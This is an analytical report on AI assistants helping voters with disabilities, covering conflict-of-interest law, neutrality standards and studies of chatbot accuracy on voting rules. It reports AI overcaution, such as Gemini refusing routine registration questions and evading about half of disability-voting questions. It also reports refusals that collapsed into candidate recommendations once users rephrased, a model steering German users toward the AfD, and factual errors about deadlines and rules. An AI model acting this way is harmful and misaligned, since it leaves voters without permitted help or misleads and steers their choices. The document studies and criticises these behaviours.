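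Some state laws also exclude people with a stake in the result. Georgia, for example, bars candidates and their relatives from helping, according to AllOnGeorgia. By the same logic, a campaign's chatbot shouldn't help anyone mark a ballot, even though a campaign has no power over most voters.

Deployers can use this test without waiting for a court, though it isn't law. Desai and Riedl (2026) recommend a similar approach in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They argue that AI agents are software and that applying agency law to them directly is a mistake, but that the law is useful for specifying which harms to design against. They found that current computer science lacked duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest.

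Removing the conflict in advance is also safer than looking for misconduct later. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, which make decisions very quickly, on a large scale and in ways people can't interpret. Blocking a manager's access to conversations works even if nobody understands how the model produced its answers.

### Five cases

A warehouse worker with low vision might photograph an absentee ballot and ask an assistant to read it aloud, using a work account whose logs managers can read. The logs record what users send and what the assistant replies. The text of Section 208's ban on help from employers probably doesn't cover this if the employer only bought a general office tool, but the principle behind the ban clearly does, because the logs could show a manager how the worker plans to vote. Even if nobody opens the logs, a worker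 who knows that a manager might look has a reason to hide a preference or not ask for help.

The best remedy is a personal account on the worker's own device, since an employer may also monitor a work laptop. Employers that want to allow voting help on work accounts should remove administrators' access to those conversations, including through exports and backups. If they can't, the assistant should warn the worker before it accepts a photograph of a ballot or a political preference, because afterward the information is already in the log. Questions about polling hours reveal much less, so the assistant can answer them as usual.

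A union's chatbot raises a different problem if the union also endorses candidates. Section 208 bars an "officer or agent" of the voter's union from helping, but it doesn't name the union itself, as it does the employer. That gap probably makes little difference, because whoever configures the chatbot for the union is likely to be an officer or agent. A fellow member who builds a voting tool independently is in a different position, since ordinary members may help.

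Unions can tell members whom they endorse, but a conflict arises when the chatbot that does this also reads a disabled member's ballot, especially if it stores the conversation under the member's name. The union should keep endorsements separate from ballot help and disclose at the start that it configured the chatbot. When a member wants help with a ballot, the chatbot should refer them to a person they choose or to an assistant that the union doesn't run. It shouldn't pass the conversation along unless the member asks it to.

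Care homes may have more power over residents than employers have over workers, because residents depend on them for meals, medication and a place to live. Yet Section 208 doesn't generally bar care homes or their staff from helping residents vote. National Disability Rights Network's *The Right to Voter Assistance for People with Disabilities* describes a blind nursing-home resident in North Carolina whose wife normally helped him vote. Pandemic rules kept her out in 2020, and state law prohibited the staff from helping him. A federal judge ruled that he could choose a staff member to help. Louisiana, however, bars a nursing home's owner, operator, administrator and employees from helping residents vote.

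Neither the North Carolina ruling nor the Louisiana law deals with tablets. If a tablet counts as equipment, a Louisiana resident could use the home's tablet even though the nurse who set it up couldn't help. If it counts as help from the home, the ban might apply to it too. Under the conflict-of-interest test, the home should prevent its managers from reading residents' conversations with the assistant or giving it instructions about elections. On a shared tablet, each resident needs a private session that leaves nothing for the next user or staff to find. The tablet should also show who configured it and offer a simple way to call a relative or another chosen helper. A resident can still choose an aide to hold the tablet where the law allows it.

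Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, offices that provide public assistance must offer voter registration forms, give people as much help completing them as they give with their own forms, and send them to election officials. Section 208 doesn't bar a benefits agency from helping a voter unless it employs that voter. But a person who relies on a disability payment for rent may worry that a wrong answer about politics could affect the claim, particularly if the same chatbot asks about registration and income.

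The 1993 law forbids agency staff who help with registration from trying to influence an applicant's political preference. The Georgia State Election Board's *Conducting Elections* (2026) similarly bars officials who show people how to use the state's voting machines from suggesting how to vote on any candidate or question, or trying to persuade anyone to vote a particular way. An agency's chatbot should meet the same standard. The agency should keep conversations about voting out of benefits files, let people ask questions without logging in, and state plainly that the answers won't affect their benefits.

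The agency also has to keep human help available. If its staff sit down with people to complete benefits applications, a chatbot alone doesn't provide the same degree of help with registration. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission tells election offices in *Case Studies for Election Officials* (2026) that AI should "augment, not replace, human judgment". For a benefits agency, that means the chatbot should refer people to staff for help with the registration form, and to the election office or a helper they choose for help with the ballot.

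The last case involves a blind engineer who works for an AI company and uses its public assistant at home, on a personal account. If using the assistant counts as getting help from the company, then the engineer is getting help from an employer. The engineer therefore could not use the assistant, though a neighbor with the same disability could. That result makes little sense when the company offers everyone the same assistant and no manager can see the engineer's conversations.

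The Senate committee's exception for Alaska Native villages covers help that might look like "a technical violation of the employer bar". The engineer's case is similar if the company keeps managers and personnel staff out of employees' personal accounts. The company should also tell employees who can see those accounts and under what conditions. An engineer who doubts what the company says can use a competitor's assistant. If the engineer uses an internal test version and colleagues review the conversations, the problem is the same as the warehouse worker's.

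### Voters who have no other help

A strict rule could leave some people with no help. The warehouse worker may live alone and own no device that can run an assistant, and a care-home resident may have only the home's tablet. In 2022, more than 16% of the in-person voters with disabilities who needed help didn't get any, according to figures the National Disability Rights Network cites. An assistant that refused every question about voting on a work account would cause far more trouble for a worker who can't read the ballot than for one who can.

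The committee wanted an exception for small communities because of this kind of hardship, but it was thinking of places where voters had very few alternatives. That reasoning doesn't excuse an employer that can stop managers from reading its logs.

The deployer should therefore be responsible for fixing a conflict, and the voter shouldn't lose a ballot or face a penalty for using the wrong account. If the deployer can't fix it in time, the assistant should explain who may see the conversation, offer to connect the voter with a human helper, and keep helping if the voter still wants it to. It can also limit what the logs reveal. For example, it could read out every candidate's name without asking which one the voter prefers, and explain how to fill in the oval without asking for a photograph of the marked ballot.

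Consent is weak protection, however, when someone has no other source of help. Section 208 doesn't make an exception for voters who say they are happy to have their employer's help, and a worker who fears a manager may say so. A warning is better than a refusal for someone who needs to vote today, but an employer that relies on warnings year after year is choosing to keep access to workers' votes when it could give up that access.

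## What neutral help requires

Even an AI assistant whose deployer has no conflict of interest can slant an answer. Some states try to prevent this among human helpers by requiring an oath of conduct. Those oaths and the federal rules for offices that register voters provide most of what a standard for AI assistants needs, but they offer much less guidance on how to respond when a voter wants advice.

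### What helpers swear

In Texas, a helper at the polls repeats an oath aloud for each voter. In the Texas Secretary of State's *Oath of Assistance* (2023), which is still in force, the helper swears not to suggest "by word, sign, or gesture" how the voter should vote, to prepare the ballot as the voter directs, and not to tell anyone how the voter voted. The helper also swears that they didn't pressure the voter into choosing them.

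The Texas law against marking a ballot contrary to the voter's wishes also covers preparing it "without direction from the voter", according to Texas Statutes. A man who fills in his mother's ballot without asking, because he knows she always votes Republican, has therefore broken the law even if he guessed right. *Tex. Election Code Section 64.034* also includes a promise to limit help to reading and marking the ballot or directing the voter to do so, which the official form omits.

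People who help voters in Texas must also read out the entire ballot unless the voter asks to hear only parts of it. Otherwise, a helper could skip the judicial races to save time and so decide which contests the voter takes part in.

In New York's oath, as given in Counsel Stack's *§ 8-306. Voters; assistance to*, the helper promises not to "request, or seek to persuade or induce" a vote for any ticket or candidate. The ban also covers ballot proposals. The helper also swears to keep no notes of what happens in the booth and to reveal nothing about it, except in legally required testimony.

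Texas and New York seem to differ on whether a helper may give advice when a voter asks for it. A Texas helper who answers "I'd go with the judge" has suggested a vote, even though the voter asked. A New York helper could argue that answering a question isn't seeking to persuade. The Texas wording is the better model for software, because an assistant can sway a voter through the choice or order of facts even when nobody meant to persuade.

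New York voters who are entitled to help but don't choose a helper may get it from two election inspectors "not of the same political faith". Each inspector can notice if the other slants the reading of the ballot, but the voter loses some privacy because both learn the vote. Voters who only want to know how to use the machine also get instructions from two inspectors of opposing parties, who must then leave the voter to vote alone.

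### What registration offices may not do

The National Voter Registration Act sets four prohibitions for anyone who helps people register at a public assistance office or another designated agency. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 20506. Voter registration agencies*, staff must not:

- seek to influence an applicant's political preference or party registration;
- display a political preference or party allegiance of their own;
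- say or do anything whose "purpose or effect" is to discourage the applicant from registering;
- say or do anything whose purpose or effect is to make the applicant think that registering, or declining to, has any bearing on services or benefits.

The last two rules cover effects as well as intentions. A clerk who complains that the form takes too long could break the third rule without meaning to discourage anyone. That rule is a good model for software, whose makers may not know that its wording discourages people. The first rule covers only attempts to influence political preferences, so a standard for AI assistants should also cover effects on those preferences.

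Agencies must also tell applicants that they can refuse help and fill in the form in private. *Federal Agency Voter Registration is Nonpartisan* (2022), by Demos, a think tank that campaigns for voting rights, recommended the four prohibitions as a workable model for federal agencies because public assistance offices had followed them for more than twenty years. That record shows that offices can operate under the rules, but not how often staff break them.

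### Instructions for an assistant

Most of these rules translate into instructions that a developer could give an AI assistant and then check.

| Rule for people | Instruction for an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Suggest no vote by word, sign or gesture | Name candidates in ballot order and give the same kinds of facts about each. Don't praise one or describe another in loaded terms. |
| Prepare the ballot as the voter directs | Mark a choice only after the voter names it. Never infer it from an earlier remark or a saved profile. |
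| Don't pressure the voter into choosing you | Mention that the voter may use a human helper, and don't argue if they prefer one. |
| Keep no notes and reveal no vote | Don't save choices to memory, bring them up later or pass them to another app. |
| Read the whole ballot unless the voter asks for less | Read every contest, candidate and measure. If the voter wants only some, name the contests left out. |
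| Provide two officials of different parties | Before voting starts, have reviewers from different parties check any standard wording. |
| Don't influence party registration | List parties in the form's order and explain what joining one changes. |
| Display no party allegiance | Don't claim a party or play the part of a supporter. |
| Don't discourage registration | Pair each requirement with a way to meet it, and never guess that someone is ineligible. |
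| Don't link registration to benefits | State that registering or declining won't affect benefits. |

The instruction on secrecy protects voters less than a helper's promise does, because an assistant can avoid saving a choice to its memory but its maker may still keep the conversation. The assistant therefore shouldn't tell voters that nobody will know how they voted. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat who used Claude to research a primary, told a reporter that he didn't mind uploading a blank ballot but would never tell AI how he voted. That limit is sensible for someone who can see, but a blind voter who wants an assistant to check the marks on a paper ballot has to reveal the vote.

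Help from two inspectors of different parties has no close AI equivalent either. A second AI assistant can't replace the second inspector, because it belongs to no party and may have learned the same slant from much of the same text. Human reviewers from different parties come closer, but they can approve only fixed wording. An assistant writes most of its answers during the conversation, and only repeated testing can show whether those answers favor one side.

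### Where an assistant's job differs

A helper at the polls meets the legal requirement by reading out "Proposition 4" and the text beneath it, and doesn't have to explain policies. Voters will also ask an AI assistant what Proposition 4 would do, or which candidate wants to keep a bus route. Declining to answer withholds the help they came for, but an assistant that answers has to decide what to include, which the oaths don't cover.

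The oaths also cover a very short period. A man may spend all of October telling his blind sister to vote for the sheriff, then take the oath on Election Day and read her the ballot without urging her further. An AI assistant may research the candidates and read the ballot in the same conversation, particularly for an absentee voter at home. Developers can keep these tasks separate by having the assistant discuss candidates when the voter asks, but volunteer nothing about them while it reads or marks the ballot. The voter should then name each choice, even if an earlier answer made it seem obvious.

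Arkansas's limit on assistance means a dishonest helper can mislead at most six voters, whereas an assistant may give the same slanted answer to everyone who sends it the same ballot. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and treating the reply as a policy. For voting, that means asking what would happen if 1,000 undecided people in one city received the same hint.

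Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not volunteer political opinions, a restraint the document compares to that of professionals who deal with the public. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to the document's comparisons to professionals, because professionals earn trust partly by being subject to lawsuits and the loss of a license, and Claude has no license. The objection applies equally to the instructions in the table, which describe what a developer wants. Voters have reason to rely on those instructions only if tests show that the assistant follows them.

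### "Who should I vote for?"

Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles County voter who photographed her ballot, asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude at first declined, according to the New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted in July 2026. Taylor, who calls herself a liberal Democrat, then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race in detail. In the mayoral primary, Taylor wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both advanced.

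Taylor supplied the aim for the advice on the mayor's race, but the best vote for that aim depended on how close each candidate was to third place. A voter can't easily check that kind of forecast. The result doesn't show that the advice was right, because Pratt lost to both of the candidates Taylor was choosing between.

Chris Johnson, an Atlanta Republican with libertarian views, had a similar experience with ChatGPT. It resisted naming the most libertarian candidate until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, and then it suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Johnson said he felt lazy and wasn't sure everything was correct.

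An assistant that refuses to recommend how to vote, but does so when the user rephrases the question, favors people who are good at rephrasing. A voter with an intellectual disability may take the first answer as final, or may not know that naming a political leaning would change it. The refusal also does little to keep the assistant from steering voters, since persistent users get the recommendation anyway.

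### What the companies' policies allow

In 2024, OpenAI reported that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, quote that instruction but found that the models they tested usually recommended someone when pressed. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, doesn't repeat the instruction. The company now describes ChatGPT as objective by default "with the user in control", and wants it not to hide relevant facts or viewpoints to steer people. OpenAI also bans political advertising on ChatGPT and the use of its products for mass campaign messages.

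Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) promises balanced answers that help people reach their own conclusions. The rule about political opinions in Claude's constitution covers only unsolicited ones, so it doesn't settle what Claude should do when a voter asks for its opinion. Businesses that build on Claude can switch off balanced perspectives, for example in a tool for debate practice, but those that offer voting help should leave them on.

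Google used to refuse the most. In 2024 its Gemini assistant wouldn't answer "how do I register to vote in the UK" and told the user to try Google Search, Tech Monitor found. By September 2026 the company was adding polling locations and registration deadlines to Gemini, according to *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* by Google vice president Richardson (2026). The information came from state and local governments and Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information. Richardson doesn't mention requests for voting advice.

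OpenAI also uses Democracy Works' information, and Anthropic directs users to the group's TurboVote site. All three companies now help with the practical side of voting, but none of their election policies makes clear whether the assistant will recommend a candidate.

### Refusal and equal information

A complete refusal is easy to apply and treats every candidate alike, but it leaves some voters without help. Yamil Velez, a Columbia University political scientist who studies how AI persuades voters, told the Times that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", since few people will spend hours researching at the county clerk's office. A blind voter with no one to read the mailings aloud, or someone who can't follow a 65-page proposition, may leave the contest blank or pick a familiar name.

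This objection is strong against an assistant that won't discuss candidates at all, but much weaker against one that, though it won't recommend a candidate, will read out the candidates' positions, explain them in plainer words and answer questions for as long as the voter likes.

The assistant could instead give equal information about everyone on the ballot. It should look for the same things about each candidate, such as their record and their position on the main issues, and say when it finds nothing. Word count would be a poor test of equality, because matching it would mean padding one candidate's entry or cutting another's. The information will still be uneven, because an incumbent has a voting record and a newcomer has only promises.

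Describing every candidate is impractical on a long ballot. California's 2026 primary for governor had 61 candidates. At thirty seconds per candidate, a voter using a screen reader would have to listen for half an hour and still remember the earliest candidates at the end. Someone has to narrow the list, and if the assistant does it by prominence, it favors candidates who are already well known. The voter should choose the criteria, perhaps by asking for one party or for candidates who have taken a position on home care.

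### Matching candidates to a voter's priorities

Europeans have used voting advice applications since long before chatbots. These tools ask people whether they agree with a series of policy statements, compare their answers with the parties' positions and rank the parties. Germans used the best-known one, Wahl-O-Mat, 14.8 million times before the 2024 European Parliament election. Users of these tools tend to be young, educated and already interested in politics, and some people struggle with the wording of the statements.

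A chatbot can explain a statement that someone doesn't understand. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) tested one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model with 331 people in Germany before that election. Participants could ask questions freely, then choose parties and topics, respond to ten statements and get a ranked list. They typically spent about ten minutes on it, and 39% responded to all ten statements. People with less education were more likely to feel informed afterward, and participants liked the simple language. Many distrusted the chatbot because it didn't disclose its sources.

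Feeling informed is weak evidence of having learned something true. The participants also poorly represented voters who struggle with official material, because their median age was 30 and 88% had used Wahl-O-Mat before.

Atkinson and Saproza tested the advice itself. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and told it to recommend a party to each. The data covered taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy. For each issue, people had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then scored how well any party fitted a voter:

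congruence = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on an issue, zᵢ is the party's position according to a survey of political scientists, and wᵢ is the importance the voter gives the issue. If a voter is at 9 on immigration and rates its importance 5, a party at 6 loses 15 points. The total is the sum over the three issues, and a perfect match scores zero.

In just over half of cases, Gemini recommended a party that fitted the person better than the one they had voted for. Its recommendation fitted worse in about 12% of cases, and in most of the rest it was the same party. The average gain in fit was 7.84 points, equivalent to a party being about 1.5 points closer to the person on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, and people with the least education gained 32% more than those with the most.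 These results support the criticism that refusing to match voters with parties fails the people who would benefit most from matching.

The same study also gives the best evidence that matching can steer voters toward a party. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of people, while the formula alone would have recommended it to 19%, and under 15% had voted for it. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with another party on the right. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to only 2%, against 5% under the formula. The researchers suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the model's training data, or that the model may place the parties differently from the experts, but they couldn't establish the cause. A voter who received one of these recommendations would have had even less chance of noticing the problem.

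Advice on American local contests could be worse than in the German study, which used national parties with well-documented positions and expressed each voter's views as numbers. A school board candidate may have no party and only a short website. Velez told the Times that current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Some campaigns have noticed this and are publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

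### When a match becomes a recommendation

A voting match is neutral help to the extent that the priorities come from the voter and the voter can see how each candidate compares. A match always affects the choice, but that alone doesn't make it steering. A helper who answers "which of them wants to keep the library open?" also affects the choice, but the voter decided that the library mattered and asked for the fact.

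The assistant starts to recommend a candidate when it adds its own priorities, such as experience or the chance of winning, reduces the comparison to one name, or guesses what the voter cares about. A voter who mentions a wheelchair may care most about lower taxes, and an assistant that sorts candidates by their disability policies has chosen the issue for that voter. The assistant might also guess from earlier conversations, which Atkinson and Saproza warn would influence the advice people get in ordinary use. It should therefore rely only on priorities that the voter states for this election.

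A voter's stated priorities can also slant the facts an assistant presents. David Rand, a Cornell University professor who studies political persuasion by AI, told the Times that these tools tend to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's point of view. Rand had still used one for a school board election, uploading an hour-long video of a candidate forum and asking who came closest to his values. He then checked his choices with friends who followed local politics more closely. Voters without such friends need the assistant to show its sources and include facts that count against the candidate who seems to match.

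The best default is therefore to give equal information about each option and, if the voter asks, to compare them issue by issue without naming an overall winner. This loses some of the benefit that Atkinson and Saproza measured, because they tested a single recommendation. Some people will find even a short comparison too much, so the assistant can give them one issue at a time and repeat it as often as they like. It can also suggest asking someone they trust, who is free to give an opinion before either of them enters the booth.

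### A bad reply and a good one

Suppose a voter photographs a ballot with three candidates for county commissioner and writes: "I ride the paratransit van, and my property taxes are too high. Who should I vote for?" The candidates and their positions here are invented. A bad reply might read:

> I can't recommend candidates, but as a person with a disability you'll probably like Denise Kim. She has fought hard for paratransit riders, while Walter Pruitt wants to slash services. Ray Castillo is also running. Shall I mark Kim for you?

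In the first sentence, the assistant says it isn't making a recommendation and then makes one. It describes Kim in favorable terms ("has fought hard") and Pruitt in unfavorable ones (wants to "slash"), and it doesn't describe Castillo. It also leaves out property taxes, the weak point in Kim's case for this voter. By offering to mark the ballot, the assistant makes its own choice the easiest one for the voter to accept.

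A better reply would be:

> I won't choose for you, but I can compare all three candidates on the two issues you mentioned. I'll go in the order on your ballot. Walter Pruitt voted in March to end Sunday paratransit service and would keep the current property tax rate. Denise Kim would bring back Sunday paratransit service and raise the property tax rate to pay for it. Ray Castillo has no position on paratransit that I could find and would cut the property tax rate. Pruitt's vote is in the county's minutes, and the rest comes from the candidates' websites. I can read you any of those pages. If other issues matter to you, I'll check them for all three.

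This reply leaves the voter with a difficult choice, because no candidate clearly offers both better paratransit and lower taxes. Only the voter can decide whether Sunday service is worth a higher tax bill. Each entry is short and starts with the candidate's name, which makes the reply easier to follow by ear.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Pruitt has a recorded vote to defend, while the other two have only promises, and the gap in Castillo's entry may count against him even if nobody has ever asked him about paratransit. The assistant could offer to help the voter write to Castillo's campaign. If the voter replies "Kim, then", the assistant can explain how to mark the ballot for Kim without congratulating the voter or asking whether they're sure about the taxes.

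## Answering questions about voting rules correctly

Researchers can check answers about voting rules against state law, unlike answers about whom to vote for. In the one large test of questions about voting with a disability, done in 2024, more than a third of AI models' answers contained an error. Studies from 2026 that asked general questions about how to vote found far fewer errors, from none to about one answer in seven, but nobody appears to have retested the disability questions.

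### The 2024 test

Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper (2024), in *Generating Confusion*, tested five language models in July 2024 for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. They wrote 77 questions with advice from disability groups and put them to OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Most questions came from an imagined voter in a named place, such as a wheelchair user in Birmingham, Alabama, asking whether someone can bring a ballot to the car. At least one election specialist and one disability specialist reviewed each answer.

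The reviewers found 61% of the answers deficient because they contained an error, left out something essential, buried the point in a very long reply or avoided the question. Errors appeared in 38%, though some were as small as a broken link. More worryingly, a quarter of the answers could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting.

The models did best on questions about who may help a voter. Their answers often correctly excluded employers and unions, though 11 of 35 answers about help with filling in or returning a ballot were deficient. There were errors in 11 of 17 answers about absentee voting and in 41% of answers about returning a ballot electronically. Four of the five models answered that no state lets disabled voters return a ballot over the internet, but thirteen states let some disabled voters do so.

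The assistants sometimes told voters they could do something they couldn't. GPT-4 listed all 50 states as offering curbside voting, in which a poll worker brings the ballot out to the voter, although only 27 states and Washington, D.C., required or allowed it. A voter in one of the other states who relies on that answer finds out it's wrong at the polling place, perhaps too late to vote another way. The assistants also told voters that something lawful was banned. One question came from a voter in St. Louis who couldn't get from the parking lot into the polling place and wanted someone to bring a ballot out and take it back in. This is lawful curbside voting, but GPT-4 and Claude answered that Missouri bans it as "ballot harvesting", a loaded term for collecting other people's ballots. Voters are less likely to discover this kind of error because they have no reason to try something they've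 been told is illegal.

At least 24 of the models' answers also said that the Americans with Disabilities Act requires polling places to be accessible, without warning that many aren't. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 167 polling places and found at least one impediment at 83% of them.

Several errors were in details that the voter hadn't asked for. When asked whether a voter in Medford, Massachusetts, could have help at the polls, GPT-4 wrote 224 words and didn't answer until the ninth sentence. An earlier sentence gave the registration deadline as 20 days before the election, when it was 10. Someone using a screen reader would have heard the false deadline before the answer, and an unregistered voter with two weeks left might have given up on registering.

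### Fewer errors or fewer answers

Gemini had the lowest error rate of the five models, at 26%, but it gave no meaningful answer 49% of the time, more than any other model. Google was restricting Gemini's answers about elections that year. Linzer and colleagues suggest that Gemini made fewer errors partly because it answered fewer questions.

Gemini engaged with the question in 51% of cases. If all its errors fell in those cases, about half of those answers contained an error, so its lower error rate doesn't show that its answers were more reliable. Gemini also applied its restrictions inconsistently. It refused to recommend a disability organization's website, then named several organizations when the researchers asked where a disabled person should look for information on voting.

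Linzer and colleagues counted evasion as a deficiency but acknowledged that it can be safer than answering, particularly when the model names a reliable source. Whether it helps depends on what the voter can do next. A refusal that includes the election office's phone number is useful to voters who are comfortable making a call, but a bare refusal sends people back to the official website they may have been trying to avoid by using an assistant.

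Google adopted a newer form of evasion in February 2026, when it began replacing its written AI summaries of election questions in search results with lists of links. The change came during the research for *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by States United, a group that works on US elections. The lists averaged 9.6 links and didn't explain which to open first. A list of links can't misstate a deadline, but a blind voter may have to listen through several pages to find the deadline, and a voter with a cognitive disability may not know which page applies.

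The same study shows how an assistant can help without answering a question directly. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the closest polling place, which depends on the voter's address, 88.2% of its answers mentioned a state election site, compared with 33.6% of its answers to other questions. Sending the voter to the state's lookup tool is better than guessing a location or refusing to help.

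### What the 2026 tests found

In the first round of its test, in September and October 2025, States United collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in six states, using three basic questions about how to register and when elections take place. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In the second round, in January and February 2026, it collected 402 answers, mostly about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and added questions about mail ballots, polling places, candidates and counting. It found no factual errors in the second round's answers.

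The improvement is real, but the second round covered fewer states, and at least 79 of its 402 responses were Google's lists of links, which had no text that could be inaccurate. Correct answers also often left out information a voter would need. Across all questions, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in only 39.4% of its answers, so a person could learn how to register without learning where to do it. When asked who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time, which States United recorded as incomplete rather than inaccurate.

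The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, asked harder questions in a June 2026 study. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) put 15 practical questions about each of ten states to six models, in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. The researchers judged 29% of the English answers incomplete, outdated or wrong. The outdated and wrong answers made up 12% of the total, and the researchers considered only these likely to seriously mislead voters.

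That 12% probably understates the share of risky answers. The study's coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that omits a required step and so could leave a voter with a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip. Some of the omissions were less serious than that, so the share of answers that could lose someone their vote is between 12% and 29%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 84% of the time. The other four models, from Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, scored between 61% and 66%. One error could easily affect people with disabilities. Several models answered that the witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter, but since 2024 any US citizen aged 18 or over has been eligible. A voter who believed the old rule might think that a live-in caregiver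 registered in another state couldn't sign.

All six models did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out deadlines, exceptions or steps. Only 42% of Spanish answers about whether a voter could vote by mail were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

The most recent figures, from October 2026, just before the midterms, come from a study of seven chatbots by the Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate,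 and 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In one answer, Claude gave later registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Chatbots had much more trouble working out which contests a voter could vote in. The Washington Post reviewed 3,000 voter guides that it had chatbots write that autumn. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. On those figures, only about four guides in ten had the right district. Wilkins adds that just 8% of voters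 told the Pew Research Center in October that they had used a chatbot to look up election information, so few people would have relied on such guides.

### Studies that count more than errors

*Introducing NewsBench* (2026), from Forum AI, a company that tests how AI models handle news, reports that 90% of answers about the midterms were materially flawed. A flaw could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a news outlet that a foreign government controls. Factual errors alone were much less common. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained at least one.

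Even the 36% figure is a poor guide to whether a voter would get the right deadline, because the study was about news and current affairs. Forum AI's "voting-relevant" topics include Iran and the economy as well as election procedures. AI judges also graded the answers, and the company had adjusted these judges until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. The remaining 14% disagreement is larger than the error rate of about 9% for ChatGPT, the most accurate chatbot, so misgrading could have affected the results considerably.

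The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories about elections. The chatbots disputed every theory, even when the researchers kept pressing. But *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the center's finding that half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third contained a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the center's report, told Hendrix that the study didn't cover practical questions about how or where to vote.

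### Why the results differ

The headline figures run from 0% to 90% largely because the studies count different things as failures.

| Study | Subject | What counts as a failure | Failures | Factual or outdated information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzer and colleagues, July 2024 | Voting with a disability | Error, omission, excessive length or evasion | 61% | 38% |
| States United, early 2026 | Basic voting questions | Factual error | 0% | 0% |
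| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Detailed voting questions | Error, outdated information or omission | 29% | 12% |
| Dewey Square Group, via Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | Voting logistics | Error or outdated information | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | News about elections | Error, partisan lean or poor source | 90% | 36% |
| Brennan Center, via Hendrix, 2026 | Election conspiracy theories | Error or bad citation | 50% | 33% |

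Only three of the 2026 studies asked how to vote, and their error rates were 0% for States United and 12% and 13.9% for the other two. Much of that gap comes from the difficulty of the questions, and none of it from omissions, which the last column leaves out. States United's second round and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study both covered Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. States United asked, for example, when the general election was. The institute asked what happens in Arizona if the signature on a mail ballot doesn't match, and every model except Gemini gave an old deadline for fixing it, five business days after Election Day instead of five calendar days.

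The institute also picked states where the rules had recently changed or were being disputed in court, so its results are probably worse than a national average would be. About 7% of answers about Georgia were outdated or wrong, compared with 28% for Ohio. Models can also miss recent changes. Arizona moved its primary from August 4 to July 21 in early 2026, and Meta's model was still giving the August date in June.

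The wording of a question can change how fully an assistant explains the same rule. In Utah, voters have to put a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 election officials could still count a ballot without one by checking the signature. When the institute asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those said that a ballot without it could still count.

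Research on news questions found similar weaknesses. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about same-day BBC stories. The best scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions but lost 11 to 13% when they had to answer freely. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an account of the same study, reports that scores fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Voters often start from a wrong premise. For example, someone might ask which doctor should sign their mail-ballot application in a state that doesn't require a doctor's signature.

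Current assistants rarely get simple questions wrong, but they give wrong or outdated information on about one in eight detailed questions. People with disabilities are likely to ask detailed questions more often, because they often need to know the exception to a rule, such as who else may return their ballot or what happens if a shaky signature doesn't match.

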